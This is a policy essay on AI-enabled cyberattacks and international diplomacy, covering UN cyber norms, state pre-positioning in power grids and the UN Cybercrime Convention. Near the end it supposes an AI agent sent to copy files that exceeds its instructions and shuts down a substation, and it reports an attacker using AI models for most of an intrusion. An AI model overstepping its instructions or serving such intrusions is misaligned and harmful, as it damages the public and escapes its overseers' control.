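# Why governments agree that AI-enabled cyberattacks are dangerous but exempt their own operations

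## The shared danger and the point where agreement stops

In an offensive cyber operation, a government enters, disrupts or damages someone else's computer systems without their consent. Dozens of governments run such operations or say they have the means to, and hacking groups linked to some of them now use artificial intelligence. Governments also warn that criminals and terrorists could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as electricity, water, hospitals, finance and telecommunications (each state decides which systems count). Governments have found it fairly easy to agree about the threat from criminals and terrorists, but much harder to agree on rules for their own hacking.

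Both attitudes appeared within two days in May 2026, when the US president, Donald Trump, met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing. On 14 May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would discuss good practice in handling AI to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted by Semafor. Non-state actors are people or groups that do not act for a government, such as criminal gangs or terrorist organisations. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported officials' fear that such groups would use Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic that had exposed serious software flaws, to attack markets and the financial system. On the flight home the next day, Trump told reporters that he had raised Chinese hacking with Xi, and that Xi had complained in reply about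 American attacks in China. "What they do, we do too," Trump said, according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026).

China's account of the agreement was less detailed. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), Guo confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, but did not mention non-state actors. Each government still accuses the other of breaking into its infrastructure. Fortune (2025) reported China's accusation that the US National Security Agency had hacked the centre that supplies standard time to China's power, finance and transport industries.

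*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Trump's remarks as a concession of parity between the two countries' hacking. That may read too much into them. Trump freely admitted to spying but did not describe the American attacks. When reporters asked about Chinese intruders in American power grids and water plants, he answered only that it was "very possible". Spying on a government is different from preparing to black out a city, and much of the disagreement between states is about how far anyone can tell the two apart.

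### Espionage, pre-positioning and disruption

Suppose a company supplies electricity to two million people. A foreign intruder tricks an employee into giving up a password, enters the office network, and then reaches the computers engineers use to open and close circuit breakers. The intruder leaves a hidden way back in.

If the intruder only copies grid plans and engineers' emails, this is cyber espionage, which means entering a system to copy information without damaging it. The power stays on, and the company may never find out about the intrusion.

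The intruder may instead take very little and wait, occasionally checking that the way in still works. This is called pre-positioning, gaining and keeping hidden access to a system so that it could be disrupted later, for example in a war. US intelligence agencies describe the Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon this way. MeriTalk quoted their 2025 assessment, which describes access to infrastructure "for attacks during crisis or conflict", and Nextgov reported officials' theory that the purpose was to distract the American public if China invaded Taiwan. China's Foreign Ministry makes much the same charge against the United States, as in its August 2026 statement in Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026).

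An intruder in a power grid can disrupt it by opening the breakers, which blacks out the region until crews restore the supply. The attack becomes destructive if the intruder wipes the control computers or runs equipment until it breaks, and repairs may then take weeks.

The operations can be identical up to that last step. A spy copies the same grid plans that a saboteur needs, and a login that lets someone read a breaker's settings may also let them change those settings. An engineer who finds the hidden login cannot tell what its owner wanted it for, and the owner may not have decided. This makes it hard to write a rule. Banning disruption but not espionage leaves the access in place, ready for use, while banning the access would outlaw a kind of spying that Trump, for one, has boasted about.

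### What AI changes, for attackers and defenders

Most intrusions depend on a flaw in software. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Finding one used to take a skilled person weeks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence that AI helps find software flaws to be particularly strong. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. Mythos came later, and its discoveries in the spring of 2026 led banks to make urgent repairs.

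A defender can run the same search and fix what it turns up. Google did so with a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty version reached the public. But a fix only protects the organizations that install it, and Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. State hackers already use AI to study flaws once they become public, so delays in installing updates give them time to attack. If our electricity company belongs to the other 68%, it may still be exposed to a flaw that the software's maker fixed last month.

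AI agents can also do a growing share of the work in an intrusion. These systems use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. An attacker has to pick a target, find a weakness, get in, stay unnoticed and then do what they came for, and until recently people did most of this by hand. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet reported a real attack run by AI from start to finish. Models have become much stronger since, so that finding may be out of date.

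The saving in labour matters because, according to Murphy and Stone, the need for labour has kept the number of attacks down. There have always been more badly protected companies than trained people to break into them. A criminal gang would not spend two weeks of an expert's time on a small utility with little money to extort. If the same work takes some computing time and an hour of supervision, the small utility becomes worth attacking. Defenders save labour too. AI companies have announced agents that look for weaknesses and repair them without waiting for a person, and a firm with a good security team can run many of them at once.

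The third change is that more people can carry out attacks. Underground markets sell ready-made AI hacking tools and AI-written ransomware, the software gangs use to lock a victim's files and demand payment, and buyers need less skill than they once did. Bengio and colleagues thought that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI. In principle a small company gains too, because AI can give it advice that it could never afford from a specialist. But attackers can use a tool that fails half the time, while an electricity company has to be sure that an automated repair will not cut off the power, and there is no standard method for checking the quality of such tools.

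Whether all this favours attack or defence depends largely on money and effort. Murphy and Stone describe a result by the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but any fixed system has a finite number of flaws. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. Once both search a great deal, more searching helps the defender, who may find every flaw. Murphy and Stone accept the logic but object that it assumes the defender keeps up. Large technology companies do, but the firms Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organisations", with old software and thinly staffed security, do not. A good deal of critical infrastructure probably looks more like the second group.

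There is less evidence on the harm done so far. Reported attacks have increased, but better detection could explain part of the rise, and Bengio and colleagues would not say that AI had made cyberattacks worse overall. Governments are alarmed mainly by what the tools can do and how quickly they are improving.

### Which governments have offensive programmes

*The Cyber Arms Watch* (Faesen, Klimburg and colleagues, 2022), published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute, is the most careful public count. It rates 60 states twice on a scale from 0 to 5, once for what each government says about its offensive capabilities and once for what outsiders believe about them. The useful threshold is level 3. On the declared scale, it means that an official document mentions an existing capability. On the outsiders' scale, it means that the state has launched, or could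 launch, an operation with an effect beyond spying.

By that test, outsiders credited 25 of the 60 states with the ability, and 21 governments declared one. Only eleven states appear on both lists, among them the United States, China, Britain, France and Israel. Outsiders credited another fourteen with a capability that those states had not declared at that level. The extreme cases are Russia, Iran and North Korea, which received the top score from outsiders and zero for their own disclosures. Another ten, including Germany, Canada and the Netherlands, declared a capability that outsiders rated lower. Altogether, 35 states pass on at least one scale. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had by then counted 34 states suspected of sponsoring cyber operations since 2005. The similar totals are a coincidence, because the Council counted states by suspected operations, not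 by stated or perceived abilities.

So the number in 2022 was somewhere between two and three dozen, and a more exact figure would be hard to justify. Governments treat these programmes as intelligence secrets. Inspectors can count tanks and missiles, but states don't agree on what a cyber weapon is, or even a cyber force. Spying also complicates the count. Faesen and colleagues do not regard it as an attack, but they include it at the lower levels because it often comes before one. Their method also lets the single highest-rated source set a country's score, so one leaked document or exaggerated strategy paper can raise a state several places. Some of the ratings also look odd now, such as Ukraine's score of zero for perceived capability three months into a full-scale war with Russia.

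Activity figures are also hard to use. General Joshua Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, told Congress that the command had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 and expected to exceed that in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The command both defends and attacks networks, and the total does not separate the two.

### A partially shared risk

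Governments only partly share the danger of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Every government wants its own grid to be safe, but a fair number also want to keep the option of attacking someone else's. States therefore fear from criminals the same attacks that they prepare or carry out themselves. A solar storm that burned out transformers, by contrast, would threaten every government, and none has a use for one.

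A gang that locks an electricity company's control computers for ransom causes the same blackout as a foreign military unit that locks them in a crisis. American intelligence officials group criminals and foreign states together when they describe threats to their own country. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told senators as director of national intelligence that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups would keep trying to get into American networks and infrastructure to gather intelligence, create options for later disruption, or make money.

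A government may want such a capability even while fearing its spread. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that the ability to shut off another country's electricity, fuel or water is a strong means of coercion, and one that weaker states can afford. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, similarly describe Chinese hacking as leverage in peacetime and a weapon in war. Dubber and Lazar expect states to build AI agents for such attacks and rush them into service before testing is complete. This is a forecast, and they knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent. But their advice resembles the policy of the governments they write about, because they treat state development of these weapons as inevitable and propose first to keep them out of the hands of "rogue actors".

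A rule of that kind sorts attacks by who commits them, which is hard to do. Gabbard says North Korea's hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, a theft for money carried out by a state. Other governments can work through proxies, groups outside government that a state directs, pays or knowingly tolerates. The rule therefore depends on attribution, the finding, and often the public statement, that a particular actor carried out an operation. Murphy and Stone note that investigators have relied heavily on human traces, such as habits in the way someone builds an attack or malware they reuse. If AI does more of the building, investigators may find fewer such habits, and a government could more easily pass off its own operation as a crime.

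### Treaties, norms and understandings

When governments say they have "agreed" about cyberattacks, they can mean commitments of very different strength. A treaty legally binds the states that join it, and others can demand redress if a state breaks it. But a treaty may contain a state exemption, which is wording, or a gap in the wording, that leaves a government's own conduct outside the rule. A voluntary norm is a standard of conduct that states have endorsed but are not legally bound to follow. A government that ignores one can expect criticism, and perhaps sanctions if others are angry enough, but the norm by itself gives nobody a legal claim.

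An informal understanding requires even less of governments. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give the example of November 2024, when Xi and then US president Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for the policy, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this as a model for the US–China talks on AI, and advise against aiming for a treaty or even shared norms, at least until the two sides trust each other more.

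The advice suits the danger from non-state actors quite well. Neither government wants a ransomware gang to have the best hacking tools, so each has reason to guard its own models whatever the other does. But each government gains by keeping hidden access to the other's power grid, and an understanding that only records what both already wanted to do gives neither a reason to stop.

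## The UN talks on state hacking, from the 2015 norms to the 2026 Global Mechanism

Governments have discussed rules for state hacking at the United Nations since 1998. That September the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN secretary-general about "information weapons", which he thought might one day do as much damage as weapons of mass destruction. Russia then proposed a resolution that asked states for their views on the subject, including whether international principles were needed, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. American officials suspected that Russia wanted to restrict a technology in which the United States led, and to win UN approval for controlling what people read and wrote online.

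The General Assembly passed the subject to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts, or GGEs, in which 15 to 25 governments negotiated in private. Each group worked by consensus, so any member could block any sentence. The first group met in 2004 and 2005 and could not agree on a report. The second produced a short one in 2010, mostly about the threat. In 2013 the experts, among them an American, a Chinese and a Russian, agreed that international law applies to how states use information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for computers and networks). In 2015 a group of 20 governments added 11 voluntary norms, and the Assembly called on all states to use them as a guide.

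Most of the eleven norms are about cooperation. States should share information, assist a country under attack, report software flaws and stop people on their territory from attacking others. Only two are direct instructions to governments to leave certain targets alone, one covering critical infrastructure and the other the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents.

### What the infrastructure norm leaves out

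Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" ICT activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use in providing services to the public. Because of these conditions, a foreign intruder in our electricity company could do a great deal without breaching the norm.

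The norm's reference to legal obligations limits it to acts that international law already prohibits. The experts confirmed this in another paragraph, writing that norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit action" that is otherwise lawful. No treaty bans spying in general. A country may jail the spies it catches, but most governments with large intelligence services hold that spying does not in itself break international law. The law also does not protect every power station in a war. An army may attack one that supplies a military base if the expected military gain is great enough to justify the harm to civilians. A foreign unit that opened the company's breakers on those grounds could claim to have complied with the norm.

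States disagree even about what the law prohibits. In a 2024 common position, the members of the African Union wrote that a government acts unlawfully when it enters computer systems on another state's territory without permission, even if it does no harm. British governments have argued since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids such entry. Nigeria, an African Union member, may therefore consider an intrusion into an electricity company's systems illegal when Britain considers it legal.

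The norm also requires intent. Suppose a spy who is copying the company's files crashes a control computer by mistake, and a suburb loses power. The norm may not apply because the spy did not mean to damage anything, though the wording leaves it unclear whether "intentionally" covers impaired service as well as damage. A government can also claim an accident when malware aimed at one firm spreads to others, and outsiders can rarely prove what it intended. Similarly, a state that tolerates a criminal gang can say it did not "knowingly support" an attack because it knew nothing of the gang's plans.

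The norm does not cover pre-positioning because it requires damage or impairment. Copying the grid plans or leaving a hidden login damages nothing. The norm applies only when someone uses the login to open the breakers, and by then two million people have lost power. The text does not address access, so a lawyer would be stretching it to argue that a hidden login impairs service before any attack, either because it makes the grid less reliable or because the company may have to shut systems down to remove it.

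Governments were willing to write a plainer norm for emergency teams, with no clause about legal obligations. Under it, states should not harm these teams' systems or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. Perhaps this was easier because few governments saw much to gain from attacking another country's emergency staff.

The conditions about intent and damage matched American policy at the time. In a speech in Seoul in May 2015, US Secretary of State John Kerry proposed a rule against online activity that intentionally damages another country's infrastructure or impedes its use. Two years earlier Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had exposed the scale of American electronic spying, and a ban on entering foreign systems would have outlawed much of that spying. A stricter norm might have won no agreement. The experts' version still gives the victim of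 a deliberate blackout a standard that the attacker's own government has endorsed.

When governments accuse each other, they tend to quote a stricter norm than the one they agreed to. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records the US delegate telling other states in July 2026 not to conduct or support malicious activity "targeting critical infrastructure". The delegate left out the norm's conditions about law, intent and damage. A day earlier, according to the United Nations transcript for 20 July, the European Union's delegate had also described the norms as barring states from targeting each other's infrastructure. Poland's delegate said the country would keep denouncing activities such as Russian pre-positioning in water and energy systems as violations of law and norms. If the norm did cover targeting,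 it would rule out both China's hidden access to American power grids and any American access of the same kind. The United States has not offered to rewrite the norm that way.

### The breakdown of 2017

The next GGE, with 25 members, was asked to explain how international law applied, but it ended in June 2017 without a report. Its members disagreed over a passage that mentioned self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. Self-defence is the right, under Article 51 of the UN Charter, to use force against an armed attack. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts, such as breaking into a foreign server, that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoer stop. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how the sides may fight during a war.

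Michele Markoff, the American expert, blamed members who would not affirm these rules. She said they seemed to believe their states were "free to act in or through cyberspace to achieve their political ends" without any limits. The Cuban representative, Miguel Rodríguez, objected that the passage would "convert cyberspace into a theater of military operations". He thought it would legitimise sanctions, and even military action, by states claiming to be victims of hacking. He also rejected treating a malicious use of computers as an armed attack.

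Both sides still make these arguments. Switzerland spoke for 33 states, including Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Mexico and much of Europe, in the legal debate on 22 July 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. The group said that applying humanitarian law to cyber operations does not make war more likely, and that failing to apply it leaves civilians less protected. This law requires armies to distinguish hospitals from military targets and weigh the harm an attack will do to civilians. Brazil's delegate added that if applying the law meant approving of cyber warfare, the existence of humanitarian law would already legitimise the use of force.

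Cuba's delegate replied that if the law of war applies automatically, a cyberattack can count as a military attack, and a state can answer it with force in self-defence. But no impartial international body exists to establish where a cyberattack came from, the delegate argued, so a government could easily manipulate the accusation. China's delegate asked for caution because large technology companies now take part in wars, which makes it harder to tell civilians from combatants, and the law depends on that distinction.

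The Cuban argument conflates two bodies of law. The UN Charter governs when a state may use force, while humanitarian law governs how the sides must fight, whoever started the war. Armies already use cyber operations in wars, so refusing to apply humanitarian law to them would remove a restraint without keeping computers out of war. Cuba has a point that humanitarian law permits some attacks, because anyone who says it applies to power grids accepts that some grids are sometimes lawful targets.

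Its objection to self-defence and countermeasures is harder to answer. Both depend on identifying the attacker. A state with a powerful intelligence service can decide for itself who was responsible and act on that conclusion, while a weaker state may be unable to disprove the accusation. The passage Markoff defended would have restrained the United States in wartime, but it would also have confirmed an American right to retaliate, including by hacking.

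Kiribati, another weak state, disagrees with Cuba. Its delegate said the country had 120,000 people and no significant army, and could not deter or respond to a cyberattack. The delegate said international law was its only defence.

### Two tracks, then one

In 2018 the quarrel split the talks in two. Russia proposed an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which any UN member could join, and the United States proposed another GGE with 25 members. The General Assembly approved both. For about two years, many of the same diplomats discussed the same norms in both groups.

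Both groups reached consensus in 2021, the OEWG in March and the GGE in May. The GGE got past the 2017 dispute by including wording for each side. Its members named international humanitarian law and noted that it applies only in armed conflict. They also asked for more study of how and when its principles apply to ICTs, and declared that recalling those principles did not legitimise or encourage conflict. In expanding on the infrastructure norm, they sensibly advised governments to review and oversee any operation of their own that might affect another country's infrastructure, but this advice assumes that such operations will continue.

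A second OEWG took over in 2021 and held its first full session two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. It continued its work after the invasion, and its members adopted a final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The report set up a permanent forum, a major outcome according to Meyer's *Global Cyber Security* (2026), a paper for the foundation ICT4Peace. The group also created a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident, but governments still disagree about how to use it. At the July 2026 session, Russia's delegate complained that none of the countries accusing Russia of attacks had used the directory, while France and Germany said that they had raised the matter through other suitable channels.

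The final report of 2025 covered less on international law than the debates behind it. The Swiss-led group regretted that it contained no explicit language on humanitarian law, which the GGE had named in 2021. The European Union complained that the report had also dropped a reference to a Red Cross conference resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations. States did more outside the negotiated text. By July 2026, more than 100 had published their views on how the law applies, either alone or through a regional body.

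### A new treaty or the law that exists

Russia has always wanted a treaty, and in 2023 it and a handful of allies submitted its latest outline of a UN convention on "international information security". Its delegate told the July 2026 session that states can observe voluntary rules but can properly implement only treaty obligations, and that voluntary rules leave room for rival interpretations. Russia cited the UN Cybercrime Convention, a treaty on criminal hacking that 78 countries had signed by then, as proof that the world wants binding rules for computers.

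Iran's delegate made the same argument more sharply, asking why states had negotiated a new convention on cybercrime if existing law were enough. China called the Russian outline a very good basis for discussion, and Cuba said that voluntary norms let governments escape responsibility for unlawful acts. They could all cite the forum's mandate, which allows for additional binding obligations "if appropriate".

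The United States answered that "a legally binding agreement is impossible" as long as some members are attacking others. This is a weak reason by itself, since states usually write treaties to stop things that other states are doing. France made a better argument when its delegate said, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in mind, that the keenest supporters of a new treaty were violating the law that already binds them. The UN Charter is as binding as any cyber treaty could be, and it did not prevent the invasion. South Korea argued that existing law was already sufficient. Ireland saw gaps in states' understanding of the law but no significant gaps in the law itself, and called new rules premature.

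Smaller governments had a more practical objection. Kiribati had sent three people to New York, who between them handled its cybersecurity, incident response and legal work. After three years in the cybercrime negotiations, the country's networks were "not one day better defended". Its delegate wanted help with existing obligations first, but did not rule out new ones later. Brazil held that the two approaches were compatible because governments could apply existing law and still add specific rules if the discussion showed a need for them.

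Neither camp's preferred rule would restrict its own hackers very much. Even if Russia got the eleven norms made binding word for word, the infrastructure norm would cover only intentional damage that was already unlawful, so Russian intelligence officers could go on spying and hiding in foreign power grids. Russia also wants a rule requiring anyone who accuses a state to provide evidence. This has obvious merits, but it would suit a government that many others accuse and that denies everything. Russia's delegate also refused to let a voluntary checklist on the norms turn into reports by some states to others.

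Several of the threats Russia named in July come mainly from its opponents, such as Western technology companies working for armies, and satellite internet that might help people organise protests. Rules against these would mostly restrict the United States. A treaty would restrict Russia more if outsiders could check compliance, but nobody has found a reliable way to inspect for hidden code.

Western governments also give up little under their own position, though in a different way. The British delegate said that "states have the right to exercise cyber capabilities", subject to international law. Britain and the United States read that law as permitting espionage and some forms of retaliation. It does restrict them in war and forbids them to coerce another government in its own affairs, but New Zealand's delegate acknowledged that states have not settled when a cyber operation becomes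 coercive. Israel warned against assuming that rules made for the physical world apply to computers in the same way, which could leave its own forces freer to act.

Under the African Union's reading, every unauthorised entry into a foreign system is unlawful, so American, British, Russian and Chinese intelligence agencies would all be breaking the law daily. This may be why some governments want to apply existing law without adopting that reading. Cuba's proposal that states use ICTs exclusively for peaceful purposes would restrict the large powers even more. Russia and China share Cuba's wish for a treaty and its complaints about the militarisation of cyberspace, but neither offered at the July session to give up its own capabilities.

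### The Global Mechanism's first year

The Global Mechanism, the permanent forum that came out of the OEWG, replaced a series of temporary groups and, like them, takes every decision by consensus. At its first session, on 30 and 31 March 2026, states could not agree on an agenda for the second. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, Iran and Russia objected that one agenda item did not precisely follow a paragraph of the agreed mandate. The EU and Canada replied that the draft already cited the right documents, and that singling out one paragraph would reopen the deal. The United States reserved its position.

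Delegates on both sides had reason to watch how the agenda referred to the mandate, because it contains the promise to consider a treaty. They also argued over how to choose the leaders of two smaller working bodies, the dedicated thematic groups. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, planned to appoint the leaders herself after consultations, but Russia, China, Iran, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba wanted every member to approve the names.

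López got her agenda on 20 July, the first day of a five-day plenary, when nobody objected to a compromise covering 2026 and 2027. By then she had also named the four leaders, who came from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands, but some governments were still protesting.

A single objection is enough to keep a private organisation out of the talks, and both camps used this rule. According to the UN transcript of the session for outside organisations, a speaker for a youth group counted objections to more than 60 applicants. Britain regretted the exclusion of legal scholars from the University of Exeter, who had helped write a handbook on how states can set out their legal views. Estonia, with the EU's support, had objected to Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, saying it supported Russian cyber operations.

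### What governments said about AI

AI came up throughout the debate on threats, usually as a tool that others would misuse to attack faster and with less skill. The largest powers paid more attention to each other than to AI.

The US delegate did not mention AI in the national statement on threats. The delegate warned that President Trump would make countries that hurt others through cyberspace "pay a heavy price", and said the cyber domain was "about to change". American officials had addressed AI elsewhere. Canada's delegate drew attention to a joint statement by the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand on the risk that the most capable models pose to infrastructure. But the US delegate's speech did not indicate what the United States itself would or would not do with such models.

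China's delegate accused "a certain country", plainly the United States, of building AI into its offensive cyber strategies and hiring large technology companies for operations. The delegate also said the hacking abilities of the new generation of AI models had made a theoretical danger real. China proposed global standards and a system for testing the risks of large models, and complained about leaving the governance of these models to private firms and small circles of countries. The testing might reveal what American models can do. The delegate did not mention China's own military or intelligence services, and the testing would not limit what they do with Chinese models.

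Russia's delegate took up the same theme, naming the "militarization of the private sector" as a threat. The delegate said that large technology developers, including those working on AI, present themselves as neutral while supplying intelligence agencies and armed forces. Russia wanted the forum to discuss this but did not propose that governments, including its own, stop using AI in their operations.

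Türkiye made the most detailed suggestions, all in cautious terms. It asked the forum to consider:

- shared assessments of the risks from AI-enabled threats;
- voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying highly capable models;
- responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities;
- a structured way of exchanging information about AI-enabled incidents;
- closer links with other international work on AI.

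Türkiye's delegate said the list reflected a concern that capabilities once limited to a few powerful actors might reach criminal networks and terrorists. A norm on deploying models could in principle cover a government that uses one to break into a foreign power company, but Türkiye did not say so, and its proposal on access is about who gets the tools. States would be exempt here because their own operations were not mentioned.

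Other small and medium-sized states were divided about whether AI needs its own rules. Switzerland saw no need for new norms, because the existing ones apply to any technology, but it wanted the forum to consider how states can use AI responsibly. Estonia said the forum should study how AI changes cyber threats, but not negotiate rules on AI governance. Australia insisted that states must develop and use all their cyber capabilities in line with international law. It was particularly worried that AI could help attackers plan physical strikes and choose targets.

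Algeria's delegate warned that if a few actors hold the best AI tools, the digital divide becomes a security divide. France made a similar point about access to the strongest models, but judged that AI had not yet fundamentally changed the nature of attacks. Vanuatu, a Pacific state with frequent cyclones and earthquakes, feared fabricated evacuation notices that would send people towards danger. It was also one of the few states to talk about restraint as well as defence. Its delegate said the safety of countries like Vanuatu depends on the "restraint and responsibility of all states".

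No delegation that spoke on threats on 20 July proposed a limit specifically on governments' own use of AI, and neither did the United States, Russia or China the next morning. Cuba came closest, because its proposed rule of purely peaceful use would also cover AI.

Switzerland's view that the existing norms are enough is partly right. A government that unlawfully and deliberately blacks out a city breaks the 2015 norm whether a person or an AI agent opens the breakers. But the norm doesn't cover hidden access that causes no damage, or damage that wasn't intended, and AI may widen both gaps. A state that once had the staff to keep hidden access to a few dozen power companies might use agents to keep it in thousands, and the norm wouldn't cover any of this as long as the power stayed on. And if an agent sent to copy files exceeds its instructions and shuts down a substation, its government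 can say, perhaps truthfully, that it never intended any damage.

### Have the talks stalled?

The talks can fairly be called stalled on limits to state operations. The infrastructure norm still has its 2015 wording. Governments have explained it, reaffirmed it and urged each other to follow it, but in eleven years they have not extended it to hidden access or agreed on any other new limit on hacking. Meanwhile, some of them have accused one another at the talks of planning attacks on infrastructure.

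The UN talks have had more success in other respects. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in a recorded message to the July plenary that this was one of the few areas under her responsibility where states had regularly found consensus in bad times, according to the UN transcript of the opening. She has an interest in saying so, but states did issue consensus reports in 2021 and 2025 despite worsening relations among the large powers. Oman adopted the eleven norms in 2026 and built them into its national cybersecurity strategy. Small states that had no seat in most of the old expert groups can now question the large ones every year.

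The published legal positions may matter more in the long run than the negotiated reports. Customary international law develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires. If many more governments declared that any unauthorised entry is unlawful, and protested when it happened, pre-positioning would become harder to defend. Brazil's delegate had something like this in mind when warning that a state's failure to protest against another's conduct does not amount to acceptance. But the states with the largest programmes make such entries themselves, and their practice also shapes custom.

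The thematic groups will hold their first meetings in New York on 7–11 December 2026. According to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, one group will discuss emerging threats and how new technology affects critical infrastructure, and the other will discuss the basic skills and institutions that countries need to protect it. AI fits naturally into these talks, and their informal setting may produce useful advice for defenders. A limit on governments' own operations would be harder to agree, because the groups can only send draft recommendations to the plenary, where the United States, Russia or China could each block any of them alone.

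## Agreements that target criminals and terrorists and exempt governments

While diplomats argued about state hacking, another UN committee wrote a binding treaty on criminal hacking in about two and a half years. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime requires its members to outlaw certain acts, collect electronic evidence and share it. Its basic offence is entering a computer system "without right". A government officer who broke into a foreign electricity company's systems on orders would commit that offence under the law of the company's country, but probably not under the law of the government that gave the orders.

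### A Russian proposal built from a European treaty

An older treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, already dealt with many of the same issues. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Budapest in 2001. Russia was a member then and helped to negotiate the text, but never signed it, objecting to an article that lets investigators reach some data stored abroad. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, argued in Just Security that Russia's real aim was to have each government control what its people read online. He has a stake in the older treaty, but Russia's proposals support him on this point, since they included offences related to "extremism" and incitement to "subversive" activities.

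Russia first presented a draft in 2016, at a forum sponsored by its security service, the FSB, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the EU's members voted against. When the talks opened in early 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia's delegate named sovereignty and non-interference as core principles.

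Russia got a cybercrime treaty, but it was narrower than Russia had asked for because states close to the Budapest Convention insisted on a narrow text. The treaty's main provisions are copied from that convention. Iran, with Russian support, forced votes on deleting human rights safeguards and lost. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote on 24 December 2024.

Seventy-two states signed the UN Cybercrime Convention at or just after the opening ceremony in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. By early December 2026, 96 had signed, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), but only three had ratified, the step that binds a state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists them as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification.

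China and Russia signed the treaty on the first day. China never joined the Budapest Convention, and it helped Russia gather support for the new one. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, says the two used the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security bloc, to win over doubtful governments. Both groups did urge their members to sign, but that doesn't explain why Britain, France, Germany and Canada also signed. Russia's government plans to send the treaty to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations that it has not yet published.

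The United States has not signed. Under President Biden it joined the consensus in 2024 because it thought the treaty might help against ransomware and fraud, but it warned that it might not ratify until other signatories had real legal protections in place. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of the American statement lists worries about surveillance abroad and the harassment of dissidents and security researchers. A year later the State Department said only that it "continues to review the treaty", according to Malwarebytes' *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025). None of these reasons concerns America's own hacking, and the treaty's wording poses little risk to American agencies.

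### Whose permission counts

Article 7 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) requires each member to make it a crime under its own law to enter a computer system intentionally and "without right". A member may narrow the offence, for example to break-ins that defeat a security measure or aim to obtain data. Azerbaijan has done so. Articles 8 to 10 use the same phrase for intercepting communications, damaging data and seriously hindering a system, so the condition also applies when an intruder opens the breakers.

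The treaty does not define "without right". The best guide to its meaning is the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), because Article 7 is nearly identical to Article 2 of the Budapest Convention, which the report explains. Under the report's reading, a tester who breaks into a system at the owner's invitation does not act "without right". The report also says that the Budapest Convention "leaves unaffected conduct undertaken pursuant to lawful government authority", and gives protecting national security as an example. Each state decides how to put such exceptions into its own law.

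The report is about the Budapest Convention, not the UN treaty, and by its own terms it is not an authoritative interpretation of that convention. But negotiators who copied the phrase must have known how governments had read it for twenty years. Weissenstein (2024), in *The UN is moving to fight cybercrime*, described the ban to newspaper readers as one on hacking "without government permission", and reported that rights advocates had tried to remove the phrase. The advocates were more concerned about governments deciding which systems are closed than about foreign spies.

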